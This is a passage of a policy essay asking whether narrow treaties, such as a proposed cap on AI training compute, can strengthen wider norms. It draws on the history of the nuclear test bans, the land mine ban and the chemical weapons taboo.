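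A treaty can help an emerging norm reach this point. It can define what counts as a violation, which people often dispute, and give states agreed procedures for condemning violations. A treaty isn't essential, since suffrage spread rapidly even in regions where no international rule required it.

A single extra member can lead many other states to join a treaty. Suppose ten states will each join once a certain number of others have joined: 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state that needs no others joins at once. The rest are waiting for at least two members, so membership stops at one. Then negotiators bring in one of the states that needed two, perhaps by offering it aid. The treaty now has two members, which is enough for the other state that needed two. That makes three, which is enough for the next state, and so on until all ten have joined.

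This result is fragile. Suppose one of the two states that needed two members had needed three instead. Recruiting the state that still needed two would then bring in no others, because every remaining state would want at least three members. But recruiting the most reluctant state, which wanted nine, would still bring in everybody, because the state that needed two would follow as the third member. Negotiators in this situation would do better to recruit a state that would never have joined early by itself. However, the model covers only membership, not belief in the norm, and defections can spread in the same way.

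Which states join also matters because a norm may not achieve its purpose without certain states. Finnemore and Sikkink call these states critical. France and Britain were critical to the land mine norm in 1997 because they produced mines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. About 64 of the United Nations' 193 members could endorse a training cap, enough to reach the one-third mark, without preventing a single large training run. The United States and China are critical to a norm against dangerous AI. The land mine norm spread even though the United States stayed out of the treaty, but an AI norm would be of little use if the country training the most powerful systems ignored it.

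### Grafting

Advocates can win support for a new prohibition more easily by attaching it to one that people already accept. Price (1998) called this "grafting" in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a study of how campaigners against land mines taught states to see their security interests differently.

The campaigners against mines started from the established rule that armies must not target civilians. According to *A Bloodless War*, an essay on the website E-International Relations, they described mines as cruel and indiscriminate, which is how people already saw chemical and biological weapons. Defenders of mines could not give the usual reply that people, not weapons, do the killing, because a mine goes off without anyone deciding to fire it.

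Such connections are rarely obvious, and people have to argue for them. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a campaign that made little progress while it opposed "female circumcision", because the term associated the practice with male circumcision, which many societies value. The campaign gained many more supporters after its organizers renamed the practice "female genital mutilation" and presented it as violence against women, which linked it to established human rights.

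Some AI dangers are close to ones that existing rules cover. Campaigners could present a rule against AI that designs pathogens as an extension of the ban on biological weapons. A cap on large training runs is harder to connect to an existing rule. The 1998 article reports Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's argument that norms spread best across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short. A training run injures no one while it is under way, and the feared harm is several steps removed. The purpose clause in the MIRI draft could shorten that chain by linking the cap directly to the survival of everyone alive.

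Once people accept a cap, later advocates could use it to argue for other rules, which would be a direct path from a narrow rule to a wider norm. For example, they might argue that adding dangerous abilities to an existing model is just large-scale training by another route and should meet the same disapproval. Evidence of this would come from debates about acts that the treaty leaves legal, if critics compared those acts to breaking the cap and undecided governments found the comparison persuasive.

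### Pressure from within

Treaties can also change politics inside the countries that join them. The political scientist Beth Simmons made this argument about human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Even without pressure from other states, ratifying a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give people something to cite in court, and give campaigners a promise to hold their government to.

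Finnemore and Sikkink argue that advocates who hold a minority view at home can use an international norm to strengthen their position. They can do this even if their government never joined the treaty. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces 25 years of American policy on anti-personnel mines. The United States remained outside the ban, but in 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban's terms, despite longstanding military and political opposition. Bower argues that campaigners and domestic politicians kept drawing officials into arguments about the harm mines do, and exploited the gaps between what officials said and what they did. Successive administrations made concessions to soften the criticism.

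A treaty with a purpose clause would give critics stronger grounds for objecting than a treaty that only capped compute. If a company announced a dangerous system that had used little compute, an American senator could quote the government's own statement in the treaty that such systems threaten everyone. If the treaty contained only a cap, the company could answer that it had obeyed the rule. Records of court cases and legislative hearings would show whether people were using the treaty this way.

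This kind of pressure depends on courts, journalists and campaigners who can safely embarrass a government, so it would probably work less well in China than in the United States. An American negotiator might see that difference as a reason to avoid broad promises, since critics at home would hold the United States to them more strictly than critics in Beijing could hold China.

Engineers' opinions of one another may matter as much as lawsuits. Nadler argues that law changes individual attitudes mainly by shaping the values of the groups people belong to. If so, researchers would turn against reckless projects when their colleagues began to disapprove of such work, and a treaty would help only if it prompted that disapproval.

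### Institutions that keep an issue alive

A treaty organization employs people to keep working on a problem after public alarm fades. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and publicized reports of violations. In *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age* (Tannenwald and Acton), Tannenwald writes that one school of political scientists expects institutions to make states' behavior more predictable, help states reciprocate and detect cheating. On this view, norms about nuclear deterrence and disarmament should erode more easily than the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, because the first two lack comparable organizations.

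An organization's staff also bring their profession's values to their work. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how ecologists persuaded Mediterranean governments to create new agencies to clean up the sea and to staff them with like-minded people. At the World Bank, by contrast, many economists resisted projects meant to meet basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

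Whether an AI inspectorate strengthened the wider norm could depend on how its staff saw their job. Inspectors who thought they were there to prevent catastrophe might raise alarms about dangers outside their mandate, while those who thought they were there to audit chips might resist any concern they couldn't count. Hiring decisions could therefore affect the wider norm as much as the level of the cap.

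Regular meetings help as well. Miotti's 2023 draft would have members review the thresholds at least once a year. Governments arguing for a higher or lower threshold would have to say in public what it is for. Routine contact may also build trust between officials, as early theorists of European integration hoped. If institutions were having this effect, governments would keep discussing catastrophic AI even without a recent accident to prompt them. They would also start answering questions from the inspectorate that the treaty did not require them to answer.

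### Do states only sign what costs them little?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, doubt that limited rules do much to strengthen wider norms. In Tannenwald's summary, they hold that norms reflect the distribution of power and shift when it does. Downs and colleagues object more specifically that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. Mild methods of securing compliance may be enough for such shallow agreements, but this doesn't show that they could sustain an agreement that required real sacrifice.

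The objection weakens some of the mechanisms above more than others. If a treaty's cap were higher than any planned training run, rivals would learn nothing from a member's joining about how it would behave once the cap began to bind, so expectations would hardly change. Outsiders would also learn nothing about how dangerous the members thought AI was. The MIRI draft does propose a severe cap, but proposing one is easier than getting governments to agree on it.

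One reply is that governments can comply with a deep treaty even without enforcement. In the original two-state game, suppose both governments would race without a treaty and restrain themselves with one. The treaty is deep because it changes what both do. Yet neither government wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other, so the treaty needs no punishment to hold. But if the payoff from racing alone is 5, the objection stands, because governments will keep an unenforced treaty only if it requires them to give up nothing they value.

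A second reply is that an agreement can have effects beyond the conduct it requires. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against nuclear missiles. By agreeing to remain vulnerable to retaliation, the Americans and Soviets showed that neither expected to strike first. Tannenwald argues that the treaty thereby helped establish deterrence, rather than use, as the proper role of their nuclear weapons. Shallow agreements may also help campaigners, because a government that expects a promise to have no consequences may sign it without much thought, and campaigners may later hold the government to it.

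These replies show that a modest treaty could build a norm, but statistical tests are needed to find out how often treaties do. For AI, much depends on whether leaders think one side can win a race. No one can observe their payoffs directly, and years of compliance would fit either version of the game. Observers could tell the two versions apart when a government had a strong reason to break the limit, for instance if it learned that a secret training run just above the cap would give it a decisive lead over a rival that was still complying.

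## Did partial nuclear treaties strengthen the taboo on nuclear use?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best-known narrow agreement that may have strengthened a wider norm. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It didn't limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, yet no government has used them in war since 1945, and both Tannenwald and Schelling argue that restrictions on testing can reinforce the taboo on use. A cap on AI training would also restrict how a technology is developed in the hope of changing what people find acceptable.

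### The campaign to make the bomb ordinary

People had begun to distinguish nuclear weapons from conventional ones 15 years before the test ban. Tannenwald finds that nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma at first. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about 86 percent of Americans approved of it, and the US Air Force planned to drop nuclear weapons on cities in the next war as it had in the last. But President Truman treated them as a separate category. He refused to let the military keep them and instead put them under a civilian commission. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped them with radiological, chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction".

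The Eisenhower administration tried to erase the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Small battlefield nuclear weapons were becoming available, and officials thought they would cost less than large conventional armies. In October 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the government somehow had to "remove the taboo" on using them. That month, the administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. In December 1954, NATO authorized its commanders to plan on using them promptly, even if the enemy had not used any.

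Dulles spent several years trying to persuade the public to accept nuclear weapons. He pointed out that conventional bombing had also destroyed German cities, and argued in a 1957 article that newer weapons could confine their blast and radiation largely to the target. Some of this was meant to impress Moscow, but Tannenwald quotes internal records in which officials worried about moral objections at home and among allies. Dulles told colleagues that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought using such weapons was wrong on religious grounds.

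Meanwhile, American and Soviet tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, a protest movement grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Its members circulated petitions, trespassed on weapons sites and sailed boats into testing zones. Tannenwald argues that the fear of fallout led people to see nuclear weapons less as very large explosives and more as a kind of poison. By the mid-1950s, polls showed that most Americans favored never using nuclear weapons first.

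In May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept the general use of nuclear weapons in local wars. If the United States used them anyway, he said, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as Germany had been. Eisenhower said in August 1958 that even the new thermonuclear weapons were not as powerful as world opinion.

Neither man shared the taboo, and Dulles predicted that it would eventually fade. Their complaints are good evidence that it existed, because they were privately describing a constraint they wanted to be rid of. The complaints also show that a norm can restrain leaders who don't believe in it. The taboo also restrained Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who didn't share it either, during the Vietnam War. In Tannenwald's account, Nixon could talk about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but both men knew that other people's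 beliefs ruled it out.

### From the test ban to the ABM Treaty

The protests led the three nuclear powers to suspend testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed, but in 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. Tannenwald briefly argues that the treaty confirmed that nuclear weapons were special, because states had never before banned the testing of a weapon. Dulles had maintained that a small nuclear weapon was much like any other munition, but the treaty restricted nuclear testing in a way that states had never restricted the testing of artillery shells.

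People might also have understood the treaty as a public health measure, because it let states test underground, where most of the fallout would stay. A government could want to keep radioactive strontium out of milk and still consider nuclear weapons an acceptable way to stop a Soviet tank army.

Later agreements dealt more directly with war. *Institutionalizing the taboo, 1960–1989* (Tannenwald, 2009) describes how arms control institutionalized a tentative taboo from the early 1960s. The Latin American nuclear-free zone of 1967 led the United States to accept its first legal restriction on its right to use nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 left both superpowers open to retaliation, and Tannenwald regards it as effectively a ban on strategic first use. In 1978 the nuclear powers offered "negative security assurances", promising not to use nuclear weapons against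 non-nuclear members of the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald thinks these agreements together raised the burden of proof for using nuclear weapons, because they added forums where a government would have to defend that decision. An American president who used nuclear weapons against a Latin American country, for example, would have to answer to the members of the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone as well as to the United Nations and Congress.

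However, only some of these agreements are evidence of spillover. The security assurances and the Latin American zone restricted nuclear use itself, so if they strengthened the norm against it, that was their purpose. The test ban and the ABM Treaty are better comparisons for a training cap because they regulated testing and missile defenses rather than nuclear use.

Two American decisions of the 1970s suggest that disapproval spread to things no treaty banned. One was the government's decision in 1974 to end its program of "peaceful nuclear explosions" for industrial purposes, which the US Atomic Energy Commission had been eager to promote. During the negotiations on the Nonproliferation Treaty, the government's arms control agency had wanted to define nuclear weapons broadly enough to include these explosions. Doubts about feasibility and the environment contributed to the program's end,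 but officials also found that it interfered with arms control and feared that it made nuclear weapons more appealing.

The other concerned the neutron bomb, a small warhead that produces less blast and heat but more radiation than other nuclear weapons. It could in principle have met the traditional requirements of a just war better than the huge warheads already in the arsenal. Opponents objected that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and after an international outcry in 1977 and 1978, President Carter chose not to build it. The objection makes little sense unless people already cared more about the line between nuclear and conventional weapons than about the damage a particular weapon would do. But a revived protest movement was mainly responsible for this outcome, and it is hard to say how much the treaties had helped to shape public opinion beforehand.

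### Which came first?

Dulles complained of a taboo in 1953, ten years before the test ban, so the treaty can't have created it, though it might have strengthened it. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* quotes Schelling's Nobel lecture, in which he gives much of the credit for non-use to the taboo Dulles noticed and says the weapons are under "a now much heavier curse". Something strengthened the taboo after 1953, and the treaties are one possible cause.

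Several other developments could each have strengthened the taboo without a treaty, and Tannenwald cites all of them to explain why it became institutionalized. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened leaders on both sides, which would have made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons and more willing to sign treaties. Newly independent countries gained a majority in the UN General Assembly and from 1961 passed resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity. In Washington, the State Department, Congress and the arms control agency gained influence while the military lost it. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who ran the Defense and State departments in the 1960s, personally found the idea of using the weapons largely unthinkable.

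Non-use also reinforced itself. *Nuclear Deterrence for the Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says President Lyndon Johnson believed that the many dangerous years without nuclear use had become an asset worth protecting. Every crisis that ended without a nuclear explosion made that asset more valuable, regardless of the test ban's effect.

The available cases of treaty members and outsiders give little support to the idea that the treaties strengthened the taboo. China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. When it exploded its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a promise that the United States and Britain, both members, have never made. India, which has not signed the later treaty banning all tests, conducted tests in 1998 and announced a no-first-use policy the next year. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's place in the 1963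 treaty but dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge in 1993. In 2000 it said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack.

These pledges seem to depend more on military strength than on membership in test bans. Russia withdrew its pledge when its conventional forces were weak. Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces than India, rejected India's offer of a joint pledge. Pledges are an imperfect measure of a taboo, though, because leaders may reserve the right to use nuclear weapons even if they would never do so.

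There is also some evidence that officials accepted narrow commitments to avoid broad ones. Tannenwald cites a 1966 State Department telegram on why American arms control officials favored giving assurances to non-nuclear states. They hoped to attract more countries to the Nonproliferation Treaty, but they also wanted a stronger case against "disadvantageous limitations" such as a no-first-use pledge. The United States never gave that pledge, but some analysts thought its policy was moving toward no first use in practice.

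### Other reasons not to use nuclear weapons

Even if the treaties strengthened the taboo, other things may explain most of the restraint. The usual explanation is that governments did not use nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* sets out the cases that deterrence explains poorly. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and an overwhelming lead for some years afterward. It later fought North Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, though neither could retaliate in kind. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

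She also notes that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them. China did so in Korea, Argentina in the Falklands, and Iraq in 1991. These governments may have counted on a widespread aversion to nuclear use, but they may equally have reasoned that their attacks were too limited to provoke a nuclear response.

Deterrence might explain some of these cases. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers in the Soviet Union and China, so an American president had to consider retaliation. The Falklands and Gulf wars are harder to explain by deterrence. Tannenwald says that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, but she expressly does not say that it accounts for most of non-use, and she allows for luck. The political scientist John Mueller goes further and argues that nuclear weapons were irrelevant, because major war was becoming obsolete among industrialized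 countries anyway.

Another rival explanation is that governments hold back for fear of setting a precedent, which could leave others feeling free to use nuclear weapons later, perhaps against them. The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers the word "tradition" to "taboo" because he thinks prudence explains non-use. Tannenwald replies that leaders have spoken of a moral obligation as well as a risk. Rusk wrote that if the United States had used nuclear weapons again, it would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations.

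The two views differ on what would follow a violation. A tradition based on precedent should collapse quickly, as other states conclude that the rule is gone, whereas a taboo could survive if they responded with horror and punished the violator. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so neither prediction has been tested. Tannenwald herself thinks the nuclear taboo is more fragile than most, and that a single limited use might destroy it.

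Nuclear weapons may also have gone unused because they had little military value. A hydrogen bomb is far too destructive for most military purposes, and better conventional forces reduced the need for small nuclear weapons. But the taboo helped to create those forces. In 1959 State Department officials argued for larger conventional forces as the key to using force in a politically acceptable way, and the Kennedy administration then invested in conventional alternatives. By the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons, although Tannenwald thinks a small one would have been militarily useful in the desert and would have killed few civilians.

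If leaders think a weapon is unacceptable, they buy substitutes, which later make the weapon look unnecessary. Researchers who then attribute non-use to a lack of military need will underestimate the norm against using it. The same would happen with AI. A country that accepted a training cap might invest in smaller, specialized systems until it no longer wanted large ones. It would then be hard to tell whether the country stayed below the cap because it disapproved of large systems or because it didn't need them.

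### Testing moved underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not slow the development of nuclear weapons. By the standard counts, governments conducted roughly 580 tests in the 18 years before the treaty and roughly 1,460 between its signing and the adoption of a full ban in 1996. The average rose from about 32 a year to about 44, though the earlier figure includes the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. According to an anniversary article on the blog of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a disarmament group, all the nuclear powers went on testing underground to develop new weapons (IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026)). Their arsenals held nearly 70,000 warheads at the height of the arms race in the 1980s.

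The treaty also did not quickly change the behavior of states outside it. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. They may have stopped because a norm was spreading, but both had also learned to test underground.

The public lost interest as well. The protest movement had drawn its largest crowds over fallout, and the treaty removed most of it. Parents no longer had to worry about fallout in milk, though engineers kept designing new warheads out of public view. Tannenwald instead attributes the decline to activists turning their attention to the Vietnam War. The United States sent its first combat units to Vietnam in 1965, so a sharp fall in protest during 1963 and 1964 would suggest that the treaty played a part. Both explanations could be true, since a movement that has just won its most popular demand loses members more easily to another cause.

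Mass protest returned in the early 1980s, when millions of people demonstrated against nuclear weapons. Tannenwald credits them with helping to bring the Reagan administration back to arms control talks. But for more than a decade before that, the treaty's supporters had no mass movement to demand the next step after the test ban.

The taboo on nuclear use grew stronger while tests became more frequent and arsenals expanded. Tannenwald describes the weapons and the attitudes as moving in opposite directions. Some of the strengthening may therefore have come from fear of the arms race rather than reassurance from treaties.

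### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground and peaceful ones. It is not in force because all 44 listed states must ratify it first. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, including only 35 of those 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

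Testing almost stopped anyway. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the confirmed tests since then, the last of them by North Korea in 2017.

Some of the states that observe the CTBT, which isn't yet binding law, had stopped testing before the treaty existed, so their restraint is weaker evidence of a norm than it first appears. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992, so the treaty partly recorded a change that had already happened. France and China provide better evidence of an effect. Both were still testing during the negotiations, finished their programs in 1996, and signed that September. The approaching treaty probably gave them a deadline for finishing their tests.

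Self-interest may explain much of the restraint since then. The United States has conducted about half of all nuclear tests and has more data from them than anyone else. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025), an article in the trade publication Defense News, expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. An American president could therefore oppose testing simply to protect a lead. China has conducted only about 45 tests and has more to learn from new ones, so its restraint, if genuine, is harder to attribute to self-interest.

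The treaty also created an institution that operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a network of stations that detect explosions and airborne radioactive particles. More than 90 percent of the planned 337 sites are operating, and Russia hosts 32 of them. Robert Floyd, the organization's head, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that Russia completed the last of its sites after withdrawing its ratification and still sends its data to Vienna. Russian experts also joined an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, where about 250 specialists practiced searching for evidence of a secret test.

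The US Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999. Krepon, in *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo*, quotes Schelling as saying he never heard either side use his argument about the treaty's effect on attitudes to nuclear weapons. Senators who expect a treaty to affect only testing will judge it on matters like verification and the reliability of old warheads, and they may reject it even if its wider effect would outweigh those concerns.

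### Testing and arms control in 2026

The norm against testing is now under greater strain than at any time since 1996. In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy tests them all the time without nuclear explosions.

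In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the United States was ready to match low-yield tests that it accused China and Russia of conducting in secret. The evidence against China, reported in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026), was a magnitude 2.75 event that instruments in Kazakhstan recorded on June 22, 2020. Yeaw considered it almost certainly an explosion. China called the charge "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The CTBTO detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but Floyd said its monitors can only detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

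Outsiders can't reliably tell who has broken a ban on all nuclear explosions when the yields are very low, even though the rule sounds perfectly clear. Yeaw called the treaty "basically a fig leaf" for that reason. Suspicion can weaken a norm even if everyone is complying, because a government that believes its rivals are cheating has a motive and an excuse to cheat too. A cap on AI training could have the same problem, since it would also be hardest to verify among small violators.

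The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by November 2026. In March, another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). On September 30 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada. Its purpose was to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests, as NNSA (2026) announced the same day.

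American officials have justified a return to testing by saying that others broke the rule first, which concedes something to the norm. China and Russia deny breaking it, which they would have little reason to do if no one minded. DiNanno also said there had been no discussion of testing in the atmosphere, and Yeaw mocked critics for suggesting it. The 1963 limit thus seems more secure than the broader 1996 one, even among officials who want to test. That may reflect 60 years of habit, or just that weapons designers can learn most of what they need from underground tests.

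If one major power tested a nuclear weapon, others would probably follow. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* quotes Floyd's warning that a "domino effect" could get out of control, and notes that Russia has promised to resume testing if the United States does. In this reverse cascade, each defection would make the next more likely, so a moratorium that depends on everyone else's restraint can last for decades and then end within a year or two.

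New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China.

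Nine months later, the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) says they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. President Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The leaders thus still affirmed the wider norm after letting the narrower limits lapse. But affirming it required no concessions, and a norm that has lost its supporting treaties might weaken for years before a crisis revealed it.

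### A rule on development and a norm on use

The test ban probably somewhat reinforced an existing taboo. Governments already treated nuclear weapons as different from other weapons, and the ban publicly reaffirmed that distinction. The size of this effect is unknown, and the protests are a more likely cause of the change in attitudes, since they preceded the treaty and helped bring it about. Survey experiments have also raised doubts about how deeply the American public holds the taboo today.

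Fallout from nuclear tests harmed people far away, and the radiation they found in their food gave them some idea of what a nuclear war would do. Opposition to testing could therefore grow into opposition to the weapons. Large AI training runs have no obvious equivalent to fallout.

The nuclear record is least encouraging on development, which is what a training cap is meant to restrain. Governments have kept nuclear weapons for eight decades without using them in war, so a taboo on use could protect people even while engineers built better bombs. Such a taboo would also work for some AI dangers, since a state could own a system capable of shutting down a rival's power grid and never use it. But those who want to prohibit superintelligence fear that a finished system might escape control without anyone deciding to use it. A norm against use alone would not prevent that.

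## How did a ban on gas shells become a taboo on chemical weapons?

The international rule against chemical weapons began in 1899 as a ban on gas shells. It failed badly in the First World War, when armies used gas on a huge scale. By 1993 it covered making and owning any chemical weapon, so it restricted development as well as use, whereas the nuclear taboo has never restricted development.

### A ban on a weapon nobody had

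At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applied only in wars among the signatories and lapsed once a non-signatory joined in. No army had such a shell, so the agreement had almost no depth, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. According to *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald's comparison of the chemical and nuclear taboos, delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered.

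The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no logic in forbidding armies to choke soldiers with gas while navies could drown sailors with torpedoes. Gas shells did not yet exist, but they already carried a little stigma. Price (1995) reports in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that a member of the American commission noticed "a certain disposition" among the other delegates to regard the US position as odious.

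The political scientist Richard Price, whose study of land mines described grafting, used a method called genealogy in the 1995 article and a 1997 book, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. The method, which he took from Nietzsche and Foucault, traces an institution through the accidents that shaped it, without assuming that its present purpose explains why people created it.

Armies usually adopt a new weapon, improve it and grow used to it. In Price's account, the declaration interrupted this process by putting gas in a forbidden category before any general had a reason to defend it. When armies did use gas, people argued about whether anyone should use it at all. With submarines or artillery, they objected only to particular uses, such as attacks on civilians. The forbidden category also survived violations. Later governments could revive it easily by presenting each new ban as a return to existing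 law. Price and Tannenwald doubt that states would have agreed on the later bans without that category.

If Price is right, a rule that requires nothing of states when they adopt it can still matter decades later, provided they adopt it early enough. A training cap at the level in the MIRI draft would come late by this standard, since companies had already trained dozens of models above that level by 2025. A ban on superintelligence is closer to the 1899 declaration because nobody has built superintelligence yet.

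### The gaps in the text

On April 22, 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometers of front and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The German official history of the war, which Humphries and Maker (2007) present in English in *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915*, maintains that this broke no law. Its authors relied on almost every limit in the declaration:

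- The declaration covered projectiles, and a cylinder is not a projectile.
- Germany's earlier gas shell also contained explosive, so spreading gas was not its sole object.
- Turkey, which they described as a non-signatory, had entered the war in November 1914, so the declaration might no longer have applied.

They also accused France of breaking the law first, because its gas rifle grenades had no purpose except to spread gas.

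In the House of Commons that May, a British minister, Harold Tennant, conceded the point about projectiles but replied that the declaration was obviously aimed at the spreading of gas, whatever the means (Hansard, 1915). His reading was reasonable, but he had to infer the purpose because the text stated none beyond a reference to the sentiments of an earlier declaration.

The rule failed completely as a restraint. Every major army on the Western Front used gas, which killed around 90,000 soldiers in the war by the usual estimate. The Germans openly defended gas as no crueler than blowing men apart with artillery, which challenged the idea that it belonged in a separate category.

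Developers could treat a training cap the same way. A company might claim that it had only adapted an old model, or that five linked training runs were separate. Negotiators can close the loopholes they foresee, as the MIRI draft does with post-training. But the delegates of 1899 had never seen the weapon they were writing about, and they did not foresee that gas would be released from cylinders. If they had included a clause stating the ban's purpose, Tennant could have quoted it.

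### The ban returns in 1925

Gas became more frightening after the war, partly because its supporters exaggerated its power. According to Price and Tannenwald, the chemical industry and military gas departments in the United States and Britain spread alarming accounts of new gases, hoping to win protective tariffs and avoid budget cuts. Opponents of gas gave the public similar warnings. The supporters' campaign backfired, and governments came under pressure to ban the weapon.

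At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

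The protocol dropped the wording about projectiles and covered the use in war of all poisonous gases, similar liquids and "bacteriological methods of warfare". The signatories said in its preamble, reproduced in ICRC's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), that earlier treaties had already declared the prohibition, as we would expect if Price is right. Yet the old declaration had little legal force by then, and *Geneva Protocol at 90*, an article on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, describes it as defunct. Diplomats may have cited it out of habit, and a war with about a million gas casualties might have led to a ban even without a precedent.

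But experience of gas did not lead everyone to condemn it. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) quotes the American Legion, a veterans' organization, which declared in 1926 that gas was "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Senator David Reed told the US Senate that the protocol would force American troops to shell and bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded with gas for an hour. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Artillery killed far more soldiers than gas did, yet nobody banned it, so suffering alone can't explain why states singled out gas. Price's argument is most persuasive on this point.

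The protocol left states free to develop, make and store gas, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* shows that Britain and the Soviet Union accepted the ban only toward other members, and only as long as an enemy and its allies obeyed it. In practice, members had promised one another not to use gas first.

### A world war almost without gas

All the main powers had poison gas in the Second World War, but none used it on the battlefields of Europe. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Germany murdered people with it in its extermination camps.

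Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. According to EuropeNow's review of *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a history of Allied policy by Marion Girard Dorsey, the Allies would have turned to gas if their enemies had used it first. Price himself thinks this fear was Hitler's main reason for holding back. Legro (2000) adds that Germany also had practical reasons, since many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, raw materials ran short, and Germany was winning early on without gas.

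Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for restraint in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald say that the United States faced no threat of retaliation in kind from Japan, and an American general, Alden Waitt, called gas the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves. President Roosevelt personally opposed using it, and American restraint may have depended on him as much as on a norm. He died in April 1945, and Price wonders whether Truman would have used gas if the island campaign had gone on for another year or two.

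Price and Tannenwald also argue that the rival explanations partly depend on the norm. Cities on both sides suffered terrible bombing, so it is odd that the two sides especially feared retaliation with gas, unless law and politics had already set it apart. Armies were unprepared for gas partly because legal and moral objections had kept it from becoming a standard weapon.

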